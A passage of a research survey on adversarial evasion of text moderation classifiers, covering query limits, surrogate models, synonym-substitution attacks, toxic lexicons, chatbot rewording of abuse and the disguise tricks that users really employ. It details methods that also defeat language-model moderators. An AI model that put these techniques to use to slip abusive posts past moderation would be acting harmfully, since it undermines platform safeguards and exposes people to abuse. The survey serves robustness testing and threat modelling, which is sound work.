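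Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to draw between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flags. This sometimes took far more unflagged queries, at least 350 times as many for one attack. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) adapts the search to any relative weighting of flagged and unflagged queries, so that the attacker avoids flags only when doing so is worth the extra unflagged queries.

Word-by-word attacks on text probably do even worse by this measure than attacks on images. They start with a post that the system removes and stop soon after they find a version it accepts, so nearly all their queries are flagged. A decision-only search starts from an accepted text and should draw fewer flags. On a live platform, though, every accepted version is published, so the attacker would leave many garbled drafts on the forum.

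Meta's published rules give an idea of how flagged posts limit an attacker's attempts. A strike is a mark against an account for a violation, although not every violation results in one. For most violations on Facebook, the first strike brings a warning and the next five block particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the account from posting for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for a week, and the tenth and any later ones for 30 days each. An account that received a strike for every rejected version would have spent 41 days unable to post by the end of its tenth penalty, so it could not plausibly make the 110 queries that TextFooler uses on a short review.

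A reader of Meta's rules cannot work out exactly how many strikes an account can receive before Meta disables it. Meta's *Disabling accounts* says that 30-day blocks or removal of the account may follow five strikes, and the Oversight Board criticised Meta for this contradiction. The Board also found that Instagram is more lenient towards repeated attempts. Meta told the Board that Instagram accounts lose only the ability to broadcast live before Meta disables them. The account in the Board's case had received ten such restrictions, seven of them for 30 days, and could still publish ordinary posts throughout. For severe violations, however, Meta may disable an account after a single post.

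Query budgets in research seldom reflect limits like these. *TextHacker* (2022) notes that a target could block an attacker who sends too many queries in a short time, but the "limited" budget in its tests goes up to 2,000. Eykholt and colleagues trace such large budgets to an influential recommendation to test defences against attackers who can query the model freely. Such tests are a reasonable way to look for weaknesses in a model, but they ignore how visible the queries would be to defenders. If a test is meant to represent a platform user, the threat model should state how many attempts the attacker can make, over what period and from how many accounts, and how many attempts the platform may reject. A query count alone is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort because it leaves out time and expertise.

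### Practising on a surrogate

Researchers usually get round these limits by assuming that the attacker practises on a surrogate classifier. Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, argue that a website would easily notice hundreds of queries that differ by only a word or so. In practice, the attacker needs a local classifier that is an exact copy of the website's or close to it. The attacker makes all the queries there and submits only the final version. The platform receives a single post, so its automation layer has no series of similar queries to detect.

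The surrogate gives the attacker unlimited private scores in place of the platform's feedback, but the scores are useful only if the two systems make the same mistakes. Rusert and Srinivasan gave their attacker an exact copy of the classifier, which they acknowledge favours the attacker. Their results show that even this may not be enough. They were testing Sample Shielding, a defence that classifies many random samples of a text and takes a majority vote, so that a few altered words affect only some of the votes. On long film reviews, TextFooler succeeded in 99% of its attacks against an undefended BERT classifier. When the website added the defence without the attacker's knowledge, the attacker's copy lacked it, and 14% of attacks succeeded.

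When the attacker also added the defence to the private copy, the attack's success rate fell further, to 6%. Random sampling could give the same text different answers, which made the copy's feedback unreliable too. This second test used only 100 texts. The attack was also not adapted to the randomness, for instance by repeating each query and averaging the answers, so a determined attacker might do better than 6%.

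Exact copies of the classifier are also hard to get. Rusert (2024) points out in *VertAttack* that websites rarely reveal which classifier they use, and so tested the attack with scores from a different model. The attack changes how selected words look but not the words themselves. Averaged over several text collections, it lowered BERT's accuracy by 76 points when the scores came from BERT, but by only 36 when they came from another model. For RoBERTa, a later model based on BERT, the drops were 72 and 45 points.

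Which attack does more damage can also depend on whether the attacker gets scores from the target or from a different classifier. On short film reviews, three classifiers had accuracies of about 85% to 89% before any attack. With scores from the target itself, BERT-Attack reduced their average accuracy to 9.5% and VertAttack reduced it to 15.7%. With scores from a different classifier, BERT-Attack reduced it to only 66.5%, while VertAttack reduced it to 47%. A tester who assumed that the attacker had an exact copy of the target would have picked the wrong attack as the greater threat to a platform that keeps its model secret. Rusert also found that transferred attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of offensive-language classifiers.

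An attack "transfers" when a text that fools one classifier also fools another. For a text that fools the attacker's surrogate to get past a platform, the platform's classifier must share the weakness that the text exploits, and no update can have removed it. The platform's preprocessing must also leave the perturbation in place. The text's score must fall below the platform's threshold, which the attacker usually doesn't know. If both classifiers score a text at 0.45, it passes when the threshold is 0.50 but is blocked when the threshold is 0.40. The account must also get through the platform's other moderation layers.

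In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied which differences between classifiers most affect whether an attack on one also works on another. They attacked 63 models and tried the successful texts on the others. Their baseline was the transfer rate between two models with the same design that had started training from different random values. With one synonym attack on news items, changing how the model splits text, for example into characters instead of whole words, lowered the transfer rate by about 29 points from this baseline. A different architecture lowered it by 20 points, different word embeddings by 9 and a different size by 7. The order was the same for a second attack and a second text collection, but the differences were much smaller for the second attack.

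Transfer also works better in some directions than in others. In the same test on news items, texts that fooled an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, fooled models of the BERT family only 19.0% of the time, while texts that fooled the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time. Even between LSTMs, the rate was only 44.8%. An old, simple surrogate is therefore a poor way to find texts that will fool a modern classifier.

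If an attack succeeds on 80% of texts against an LSTM surrogate and 19% of those successes transfer to the platform's BERT classifier, about 15% of the original texts get past the classifier. Yuan and colleagues found that texts transfer more often when they are made to fool a small group of dissimilar models together. They trained all their models on the same data, so an attacker who has to guess what data a platform used may get lower rates.

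### Three queries and 370 survey participants

Attackers can also manage with few queries without a surrogate. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, a study from June 2026, assumes an attacker with an ordinary account who sees whether a text passes, and sometimes a score, though the attack needs only the decision. The attacker may submit at most three versions of each text, because repeated submissions could lead to rate limits, account restrictions or human review. Under Facebook's published penalties, two rejections before a success would normally result in a warning and perhaps the temporary loss of a few features, which an ordinary user could tolerate.

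The attack exploits a difference between how people and programs read text. The study tested it on thirteen moderation systems, including commercial services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. With three queries, the attack reduced detection to less than 1% of the texts, while people still recognised the harmful content more than 86% of the time. One query was often enough. Across ten of the systems and five categories of harm, a single query reduced detection rates from 45–100% to 0–17%. GPT-4o detected at least 89% of the unaltered texts in every category, but at most 4.4% of the altered ones.

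The human figures are probably somewhat high for casual readers, because participants knew that the study concerned harmful language. But in two control surveys of only harmless texts, participants reported harm in just 2.7% and 3.4% of their judgments, so they were not simply calling everything harmful. A larger difference from a real platform is that the queries went directly to the moderation systems, with no account checks or human reviewers.

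This attacker has very little access but considerable resources. Before sending any queries, the researchers ran a two-round study with paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. In the first round, 120 people compared 108 ways of presenting harmful text, and the researchers kept the 21 that were easiest to recognise. In the second, 250 people reported what harmful content they could find in texts presented in those 21 ways. The researchers kept the ten ways that at least 80% of participants recognised, and the attack then tried the best of these in order. The study could not show which texts the classifiers would miss, but it ensured that the attack used none of its three queries on a text that people would struggle to read.

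The study's threat model describes this help as feedback from "ordinary user interactions or small-scale surveys". Few people who had a comment deleted would survey 370 people before posting again. An organised group could, and once someone has paid for such a survey, others can use its results for free. A threat model for this attack should therefore list the ranked choices from the survey among the attacker's resources, along with the ordinary account and the three attempts, and state whether the attacker had to produce them or could find them.

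## Word lists, text collections and language models as the attacker's tools

The survey of 370 people produced an external resource, something outside the target system that helps an attacker choose changes. Other attacks use a thesaurus, a list of abusive words, a collection of old posts or a language model. Such resources are easy to overlook in a threat model. For example, the paper that introduced TextFooler states that the attacker can only query the classifier and see its scores, but the attack as designed also needs word embeddings, a grammar tool and a program that compares sentences.

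### Finding the influential words and replacing them

Attacks that swap words usually have two steps. They find the words that most influence the classifier's decision, and then look for replacements that change the decision without changing the meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler this way. They measure a word's influence with the deletion test described in the previous section:

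influence of *w* = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* without *w*)

Here *F* is the classifier's score for the text's correct category. The full formula has an extra term for cases where the deletion alone changes the predicted category. In the earlier football example, "fool" has an influence of 0.19 and "turnip" 0.14. This step takes many queries but almost no outside resources, only a list of common words, such as "the", to skip.

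TextFooler uses outside resources to find replacements. It takes up to 50 of the words nearest to the original in a set of word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. A part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, removes candidates of the wrong type. A sentence encoder, which turns whole sentences into embeddings, removes those that change the sentence's meaning too much. The attack submits the remaining versions to the classifier. If any of them fool it, the attack keeps whichever of those is closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

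Four other well-known attacks differ mainly in where their replacements come from. Ren, Deng and colleagues introduced PWWS in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (2019). PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet, a large database of English words and their synonyms. As *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains, PWWS first finds the synonym for each word that lowers the classifier's confidence most. It then orders the replacements by the size of that drop and the influence of the original word.

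In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) built the SememePSO attack around HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. One word can replace another if they have a sense with the same sememes. SememePSO searches without ranking the words, starting with 60 slightly altered copies of the text and running for up to 20 rounds. In each round it changes some words at random and makes the copies more like the best versions found so far.

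The last two attacks get their replacements from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, hide the chosen word and have BERT fill the gap, and they can also insert a new word next to it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, leave the word visible. They point out that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well suggest "dog". Even with the word visible, BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so they use a dictionary to remove antonyms when attacking review classifiers.

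| Attack | What the attacker must have | What the attacker must be able to run |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | A program that tries every listed synonym |
| SememePSO | HowNet | A part-of-speech tagger, a tool that converts words to and from their basic forms, and the search over 60 copies |
| TextFooler | Word embeddings adjusted for synonyms, a list of common words | A part-of-speech tagger and a sentence encoder |
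| BERT-Attack | A copy of BERT, a list of common words, an antonym dictionary for reviews | The language model and a sentence encoder |
| BAE | A copy of BERT | The language model, a part-of-speech tagger and a sentence encoder |

In their original form, all five also need scores from the classifier, but none requires the attacker to build a resource from scratch. TextAttack includes PWWS as a ready-made recipe, so someone who can install and run the library can use the attack without working out its design. The approach is still in use. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) uses a tool for explaining classifiers' decisions to find the influential words, then replaces them with synonyms from WordNet.

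### What the resources add

Jin and colleagues tested how much TextFooler depends on choosing the right words to replace. When they replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% of short film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. On news items the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%. Both versions used the same embeddings, tagger and encoder, so these tools achieved little without the scores used to choose which words to replace. A person who writes an insult needs those scores less, because they already know which word is insulting.

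The sentence encoder makes it harder to fool the classifier. The attack reduced accuracy on the short reviews to 11.5% with the encoder and to 6.2% without it, and it needed fewer queries without it. The encoder's benefit is that replacements match the original meaning better. In the sentence "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced the last word with "affective" when it used the encoder and with "diction" when it did not. Someone rewording a post by hand can check the meaning by reading the result. The encoder is therefore needed mainly for automated attacks, and a threat model for a manual attacker can leave it out.

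A larger database can raise the success rate, because it gives the attack more to try. In Zang and colleagues' tests, HowNet supplied 11 to 14 substitutes per word on average and WordNet only about three. For "pie", WordNet had none and HowNet had more than 60, including "pizza" but also "popcorn" and "cream". Zang and colleagues also separated the effect of the database from the effect of the search method, in attacks on a BERT classifier of short film reviews:

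| | One word at a time, most influential first | SememePSO's search over 60 copies |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 64.6% | 80.9% |
| HowNet | 74.8% | 91.2% |

Changing the database added about 10 points to the success rate with either search method, and changing the search method added about 16 with either database. The better search needs no extra language resource, but scoring 60 copies in each of 20 rounds would take 1,200 queries, far more than a platform user could make. Human ratings of validity did not differ significantly between SememePSO and the attack with WordNet and the simpler search. On the BERT classifier, raters judged 72.0% of SememePSO's altered reviews valid and 66.5% of the other attack's, compared with 90.0% of the originals.

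The evidence that language models supply better replacements is mixed. BERT-Attack reduced a classifier's accuracy on long film reviews to 11.4%, slightly lower than TextFooler's 13.6%, with 60% fewer queries. But when Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked a BERT classifier, the version of BAE that only replaces words did worse than TextFooler on six of seven text collections. BAE beat TextFooler on all seven once it could also insert words, so its advantage against this classifier came from a wider choice of edits and not simply from better replacements.

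Garg and Ramakrishnan also found that people recognised the original sentiment in 84% to 85% of reviews altered by replacement-only BAE and 79% to 83% of those altered by TextFooler. Dyrmishi and colleagues' larger survey had the opposite result, with TextFooler far ahead. Different settings, such as the similarity threshold, may explain the conflict. A tester who uses BAE should check the validity of its output under their own settings rather than rely on either study.

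Many of the supposed synonyms are also not synonyms in context. For "recommend" as used in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym. It lists "urge" and "advocate" under a different sense of the word, but PWWS puts all three on the same list. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news items. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong one.

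The other sources did worse by this standard. In lists of 30 candidates, embeddings like TextFooler's supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense. BERT supplied 0.14 when it could see the original word, as in BERT-Attack, and 0.08 when it could not, as in BAE. (Chiang and Lee attribute these two methods the other way round, but the original papers are clear.)

The standard is strict, since a word that WordNet doesn't list as a synonym may still be an acceptable replacement. Chiang and Lee also used software to guess each word's sense. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' report that PWWS preserves meaning well and that people hardly notice the changes. Annotators in Chen and colleagues' study gave toxic posts altered by PWWS an average of only 0.94 out of 2 for keeping their abusive meaning.

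### A list of toxic words from public comments

General thesauruses are less useful to attackers who want to post abuse. Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) argue in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* that ordinary synonym attacks tend to replace an offensive word with a milder one, so the post loses the meaning its author intended. Two studies therefore built resources specifically for getting past moderation.

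Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, assume that the attacker cannot see the classifier's parameters or scores. The attacker has only a rough idea of what gets flagged and access to public comments already labelled by people as toxic or not. The researchers trained a logistic regression on about 1.8 million such comments. This simple classifier gives each word a positive or negative weight and adds up the weights. They used the 50,000 words with the largest positive weights as their toxic lexicon.

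The attack makes no queries. It disguises the spelling of words in the lexicon and pads the comment with harmless words from the same text. On one collection of comments, BERT's recall, the share of toxic comments it catches, fell from 0.914 to 0.597. On a collection of tweets, recall fell from 0.721 to 0.342. The attacker had not used tweets to build the lexicon, so the lexicon was useful beyond the site it came from.

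These figures combine the disguised spelling with the padding, so they don't show how much the lexicon contributed. Kurita and colleagues noticed that it lacked some obvious swear words and suggested that a better list would strengthen the attack. A person disguising their own post would probably not have missed those words. The lexicon is more useful for disguising thousands of posts that nobody has time to read, so it suits a spam operation or a researcher better than the annoyed user from the first section.

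Kurita and colleagues also checked whether people still found the altered comments toxic. Ten participants rated 200 comments in original or altered form. The original seemed more toxic in 14% of cases, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. But half of the comments were not toxic to begin with, so if all the differences were among the toxic ones, the figure for those would be 28%. The alterations probably left most of the abuse intact, but the test was too small to rule out a moderate loss of toxicity.

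Anyone with basic programming skills could repeat this work, since the comments are public and logistic regression is a standard method. One person could also build the lexicon and share it, so a threat model should distinguish attackers who can build a lexicon from those who only have to find one.

### Eight and a half million deleted tweets

Rusert and colleagues wanted a resource that would suggest words people already use to get past moderation. They collected 13 million deleted tweets and removed those that an offensive-language classifier flagged. They expected many of the remaining 8.5 million to be offensive tweets that classifiers had missed and that users or moderators had reported, though they acknowledge that some had probably been deleted for other reasons.

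They started with word embeddings that other researchers had trained on 2 billion tweets, and trained them further on the deleted tweets. This moved evasive words closer to the offensive words they could replace. For a sample of 59 offensive words, the nearest neighbour that Google's Perspective classifier did not flag ranked, on average, 11th before this further training and third after it.

The attacker works on a surrogate that differs from the platform's classifier. They find the influential words by deletion, as TextFooler does, try the 20 nearest words in the embeddings as replacements, and send the result to the target. Rusert and colleagues ran the attack with both the ready-made and the tuned embeddings, so their results show how much the deleted tweets strengthened the attack. The table gives the average drop in the share of offensive tweets that each target caught.

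| Target | Caught before the attack | Drop with ready-made embeddings | Drop with tuned embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NULI (based on BERT) | 61% | 22 points | 26 points |
| Vradivchev (based on BERT) | 69% | 37 points | 37 points |
| MIDAS (three other neural networks that vote) | 66% | 32 points | 29 points |
| Perspective (Google's service) | 68% | 29 points | 27 points |
| Lexicon (a list of offensive words) | 54% | 21 points | 16 points |

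The tuned embeddings worked better than the ready-made ones against one target, equally well against another and worse against the other three. Across all 16 pairs of surrogate and target, the average drop was 27.7 points with the ready-made embeddings and 26.4 with the tuned ones. Without the word list, which is a weak classifier, the averages were almost identical, at 30.1 and 29.9.

Rusert and colleagues conclude that the deleted tweets help especially against classifiers based on BERT, but the individual results support this only when the surrogate is also based on BERT. In those cases, tuning increased the drop from 28 to 39 points in one direction and from 41 to 46 in the other. With other kinds of surrogate, the effect on BERT-based targets ranged from a gain of two points to a loss of six. An attacker would therefore have to know or guess the target's design and choose a similar surrogate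 for the collection to be worth the effort.

The choice of surrogate often mattered more than the choice of embeddings. With the ready-made embeddings, Perspective's recall fell by 34 points when the attacker used NULI as the surrogate and by 26 with MIDAS. Both drops were two or three points smaller with the tuned embeddings.

The method of choosing which words to replace also mattered. Instead of deleting words one by one, Rusert and colleagues tried choosing them with a separate neural network that indicates which words it gives most weight. With the tuned embeddings, this reduced the average drop from 26 to 17 points against NULI and from 27 to 16 against Perspective. As with TextFooler, the attack depended more on finding the right words to replace than on having a special source of replacements.

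The tuned embeddings may have preserved more of the tweets' meaning, which these figures don't measure. This would happen if they led to offensive words being replaced with other offensive words, where the ready-made embeddings led to milder ones. It could also explain why the tuned embeddings did worse against the word list, since some of the replacements might be on it too. Of 50 tweets altered with the tuned embeddings, 62% kept their full meaning and 34% kept part of it, according to a majority of raters. But Rusert and colleagues report no such ratings for the ready-made embeddings, so the study doesn't show whether tuning helped preserve meaning.

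The way Rusert and colleagues built the collection also conflicts with their threat model, in which the attacker doesn't know which classifier the platform uses and can query only a surrogate. They filtered the 13 million tweets with four of the five classifiers they later attacked, leaving out only Perspective, which limits queries. Doing this would give an attacker millions of the target's outputs, so the experiments on those four classifiers assume much more access than the threat model allows. The test on Perspective fits the threat model better, and there the tuned embeddings made the attack slightly weaker.

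The ready-made embeddings would have been the better choice for testing attacks by an ordinary user or a small group, because they require less work, need no access to the target and gave nearly the same result.

### Whether the attacker has to be an expert

Chen and colleagues object that many papers assume an attacker with professional knowledge of language technology, when anyone can be an attacker. They think attacks that swap words are rare in practice because of the resources and queries they need. They also consider attacks that paraphrase whole sentences unlikely, because these need a paraphrasing model. They want more research on simple attacks, but not for researchers to abandon expert ones.

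Chen and colleagues take part of their evidence from Kan Yuan and colleagues (2019), who found that people promoting illicit services online used only simple methods to disguise images. This is evidence of what attackers chose to do, but it concerns images and is several years old. Chen and colleagues' own simple attack uses some outside data, because they chose the filler words it adds by counting which words were more common in acceptable texts than in banned ones. This doesn't undermine their point, since an ordinary user could probably guess suitable words without counting.

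Attack libraries had already weakened the objection as it applies to attackers who can program. Chen and colleagues themselves ran PWWS, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SememePSO from such a library. But someone who has just had a comment deleted is unlikely to install one, and would still need a classifier to query.

Chatbots weaken the objection further, because a person can ask one in plain language to reword a post. If it will do this for an abusive post, it can replace TextFooler's embeddings, tagger and encoder, and it can change a whole sentence instead of single words. The claim that paraphrasing is unlikely because it needs a special model was reasonable when Chen and colleagues published their paper in October 2022, but it is no longer a good reason to leave paraphrasing out of a threat model for ordinary users.

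Unlike the automated attacks, however, a chatbot doesn't give the user access to the platform's threshold or its classifier's scores, so the user still has to post each version and see what happens. The limits on attempts from the previous section apply to reworded posts as much as to misspelled ones. A chatbot may also soften an insult while rewording it, as a thesaurus does, so the user has to check for this.

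Model-written text can be hard for moderation systems to catch. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write toxic replies in Chinese. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs with desired properties, to make the replies more indirect but no less hostile. Finally, smaller models disguised some of the wording. The table shows the average share of toxic texts that seven moderation services and language models missed.

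| Source of the toxic texts | Missed on average |
|---|---|
| Five public collections | 52% to 60% |
| The trained model | 59.51% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 68.36% |
| The same texts with disguised wording | 69.48% |

Most of the increase came from indirect wording. The disguises added only about one point, although much of the earlier research on evasion focuses on such changes. Miss rates also varied widely around the average. Two commercial moderation services missed over 91% of the final texts, while the language model DeepSeek-R1 missed 41.61%.

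These figures differ from TextFooler's attack success rates because Kang and colleagues compared different sets of texts instead of the same posts before and after rewording. The detectors also missed more than half of the texts in the public collections, so the added difficulty is closer to 10 points over the hardest public collection than to 69. However, the comparison included only texts that a separate check had judged toxic, so harmless output did not count as a success.

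This attacker is also an expert. Kang and colleagues prepared 12,242 training examples and trained a model with 8 billion parameters, using a second model to judge its output during reinforcement learning. They also trained four more models for the disguises and checked the results by hand. Even so, only 725 of their model's replies to 1,361 test prompts were toxic before reinforcement learning, and 1,055 were toxic after it. Someone who types a request into an ordinary chatbot has done none of this, so the 69.48% doesn't estimate how often they would succeed.

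Less preparation might be enough. Kang and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2023), who found that language models can write implicit abuse that detectors miss, and that reinforcement learning increases this effect but isn't necessary for it. But neither result concerns ordinary users. To estimate how common this attacker is, a platform would need evidence of how people produced their posts, which detection rates don't provide. It could interview users or run an experiment in which people choose their own tools.

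A tester can still include a chatbot in the threat model without claiming that most attackers use one. The threat model should give the chatbot's name and version, the instructions the user may type, the number of rewordings they may request and whether they may tell the chatbot which rewordings the platform removed. That last permission matters most, because the chatbot can use the platform's decisions to write the next rewording.

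## What ordinary users are seen to do to evade filters

Few people explain how they got a post past a filter, so researchers mostly infer it from what people publish. They read samples of toxic messages, search large collections of comments for odd spellings and, more rarely, follow users who reword a message after a filter has blocked it. The tricks they find are mostly simple, but it is harder to tell how common they are. Even a test that uses these users' spellings can model an attacker far more capable than they are.

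### Disguised messages in a sample of 2,000

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, wanted to test moderation services with tricks that people really use. They drew 2,000 texts at random from four existing collections: hate speech from Twitter, text-message spam reported on a British forum, user comments from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and abusive Chinese posts. Three annotators decided by majority whether each text was toxic and whether its writer had altered it to get past moderation. They judged 1,476 texts toxic and 121 of those (about 8%) deliberately disguised.

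Wang and colleagues sorted the disguises into eleven methods and wrote a program that applies them to other toxic texts. The table gives each method's share of the 121 messages, and then the share of abusive texts that three commercial services missed after the program disguised them. The first column adds up to 119%, presumably because some messages contained more than one disguise.

| Method | Share of disguised messages | Missed by Google | Missed by Baidu | Missed by Huawei |
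|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use words that sound alike | 36.4% | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% |
| Abbreviate | 15.7% | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% |
| Switch language | 14.9% | 57.7% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Insert extra characters (symbols / letters) | 13.2% | 57.1% / 72.7% | 0.0% / 12.1% | 2.2% / 56.2% |
| Use characters that look alike | 12.3% | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| Mask some characters | 7.4% | 50.8% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
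| Put spaces inside words | 6.6% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Split characters into parts | 5.0% | 30.9% | 16.3% | 52.7% |
| Reorder letters | 4.1% | 64.3% | 10.2% | 54.8% |
| Surround the text with harmless sentences | 2.5% | 41.7% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| Merge neighbouring characters | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In 2023, the highest rates across abuse, spam and pornography were 83.9% for Google, 82.5% for Huawei and 52.2% for Baidu. Baidu and Huawei caught almost everything that the program had disguised with symbols or spaces, probably because they remove such characters before classification. Wang and colleagues point to a Baidu patent that describes this step. The gap between Google and Baidu is harder to interpret, because Google's service apparently received English texts and the other two received Chinese ones.

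The rates cover only texts that a service had caught in their original form, and some services caught few. Huawei's caught 598 of the 1,515 unaltered texts in the abuse test, and Baidu's caught 280 of 1,000 spam messages, so most of that spam would have passed without disguise. People whose messages already get through have no reason to alter them, which may partly explain why the annotators found so few disguised ones.

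The program was also more thorough than many users would be. It had a list of the 20 words most typical of each toxic collection and altered every one that appeared in a text. When it altered only half of them, fewer texts got through. Two annotators rated the program's output 4.12 out of 5 for how likely real users were to write that way, so the individual tricks seem realistic. But a person who disguises only some insults will get fewer texts past the filter than the table suggests.

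Some users avoid the text classifier by posting their words as a picture, which the classifier can't check unless the platform extracts the text. For a follow-up study, *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram and two Chinese platforms. Annotators judged 240 of them toxic and deliberately disguised. People had scribbled on 46.3% of these and blurred 14.6%.

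### Spellings collected from real comments

A sample of 121 messages can show which kinds of tricks exist but contains few examples of each. For *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues looked for examples in more than 18 million sentences from nine sources, which they chose because they contain a lot of offensive text. The sources included Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia, news comments and private search queries.

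The program ANTHRO gives each word a code based on its sound. The code ignores most vowels and treats look-alike characters, such as "0" and "o", as the same. "Foolish" and "fooolish" therefore share a code. To find variants of a word, the program looks up other words with the same code and keeps those that differ by only a few characters. It found more than 600,000 spellings this way.

Le and colleagues then checked whether people use the spellings that ANTHRO and three earlier attacks produce. TextBugger imitates typing errors, VIPER adds accents to letters, and DeepWordBug is the character-level attack from the film-review example. For Reddit, they generated variants of five common offensive words and counted a variant as real if at least 50 different people had used it. For news sites, they generated variants of more than 3,000 offensive words and searched 34 million comments for them.

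| Source of the spellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4% (266 of 323) | 55.7% (16,000 of 29,000) |
| TextBugger | 51.6% (126 of 244) | 7.1% (11,000 of 152,000) |
| VIPER | 3.2% (1 of 31) | 0.13% (25 of 19,000) |
| DeepWordBug | 0% (0 of 31) | 0.27% (51 of 19,000) |

VIPER and DeepWordBug are poor choices for a tester who wants to imitate users. ANTHRO's lead over TextBugger is smaller in counts than in percentages. For the news test, TextBugger produced five times as many variants as ANTHRO, and about 11,000 of them were real, compared with ANTHRO's 16,000. TextBugger covers many human spellings but mixes them with a much larger number that nobody seems to use. The Reddit test also favours ANTHRO, which had collected some of its spellings from Reddit. The news test is fairer because its comments appear to have been separate from ANTHRO's sources.

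### Realistic text from an unrealistic attacker

Le and colleagues also used the spellings in an attack that works much like TextFooler but takes its replacements from ANTHRO. The attack succeeded on 71% to 82% of toxic texts against BERT and 78% to 93% against RoBERTa. People who compared its output with TextBugger's more often chose ANTHRO's as closer to the original meaning and more likely to have been written by a human.

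This makes the text realistic, but not the attacker. Le and colleagues tested Google's Perspective on 200 toxic comments. They report precision, but since every comment was toxic, the figures presumably give the share that Perspective caught. When they replaced a quarter of each comment's words at random with spellings from ANTHRO, the figure fell from 0.95 to 0.90, and with half the words replaced, it fell to 0.82. It fell to 0.12 when an attack chose the words and spellings by their effect on a classifier and could also use TextBugger's variants.

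The football fan who types "fooolish" is closer to the random test, although the fan would know to alter the insult and not the word "referee". The stronger attack needs the 18 million sentences, a program to group them and scores for one candidate after another. An ordinary user could not just download the full dictionary, because Le and colleagues keep it private and consider requests for access case by case. If a tester reports only that the spellings were "human-written", readers may mistake 0.12 for an estimate of what people achieve by hand.

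*NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023), a test set for measuring how well classifiers handle human-written spellings, requires the same care. Nobody posted its comments in their altered form. Ye and colleagues took toxic comments from a public collection, used a BERT classifier to find the most influential word in each, and replaced that word with a spelling from ANTHRO. Crowdworkers then checked the 2,120 altered comments. Ye and colleagues removed those in which workers had failed to locate the altered word, which left 1,707, and the workers approved 1,339 of these. The title of a later version of the paper describes the method better, as "mining" human-written perturbations.

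At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the same comments with one word altered. The next best classifier, a BERT model, caught 55.7% of the altered comments. This attacker is weaker than Le and colleagues' because the program makes a single change and doesn't try one spelling after another until the classifier fails, but it still uses a classifier to choose the word. Ye and colleagues deliberately included more of the rarer types of spelling, so the mixture doesn't reflect how often people use each type.

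Results like these also go out of date. In 2022, Ye and colleagues resubmitted four altered texts from attacks on Perspective that other researchers had published between 2017 and 2019. The texts had originally scored between 0.07 and 0.27 but now scored between 0.55 and 0.88, so a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would have caught all four.

### Coded words and imagined filters

Many people alter their words without knowing whether any filter would flag them. "Algospeak" is the popular name for coded words and spellings, such as "unalive" for "die", that people use because they expect an algorithm to restrict the plain ones. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) studied algospeak in the captions of 200,913 Chinese videos that summarise films. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

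Zhao chose film summaries because they contain a lot of text and often describe violence or sex, so algospeak is probably less common in other kinds of video. But the study underestimates how common it is within this sample, because Zhao counted only cases in which Latin letters replaced Chinese characters, not emojis, omitted words or euphemisms.

About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Creators altered words about killing more than those on any other topic, but still left them unchanged over 94% of the time. A simulation that disguises every sensitive word would therefore imitate these creators poorly.

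Zhao then restored the original wording in a 5% sample of the captions and ran them through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky words. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered. They raised about 4,000 flags, most of them for words that creators had left alone. Neither tool is Douyin's own classifier, so some of the other 110 alterations may have been useful, but a Douyin vice president has dismissed some of the supposedly forbidden words as rumours. The creators' knowledge of the filter seems to be largely a set of shared beliefs, some of them wrong. They apparently waste effort altering words the filter would have ignored, which attackers avoid when they use a classifier's scores to find the influential words.

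*How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a study of Chinese social media users, lists fourteen strategies against censorship. Its respondents considered satire, acronyms and sound-alike words the most effective. Sound-alike words and abbreviations were also the two most common methods in Wang and colleagues' sample, which suggests that people choose tricks they think work. Satire is not among the eleven methods in that sample, because it may not involve altering any words.

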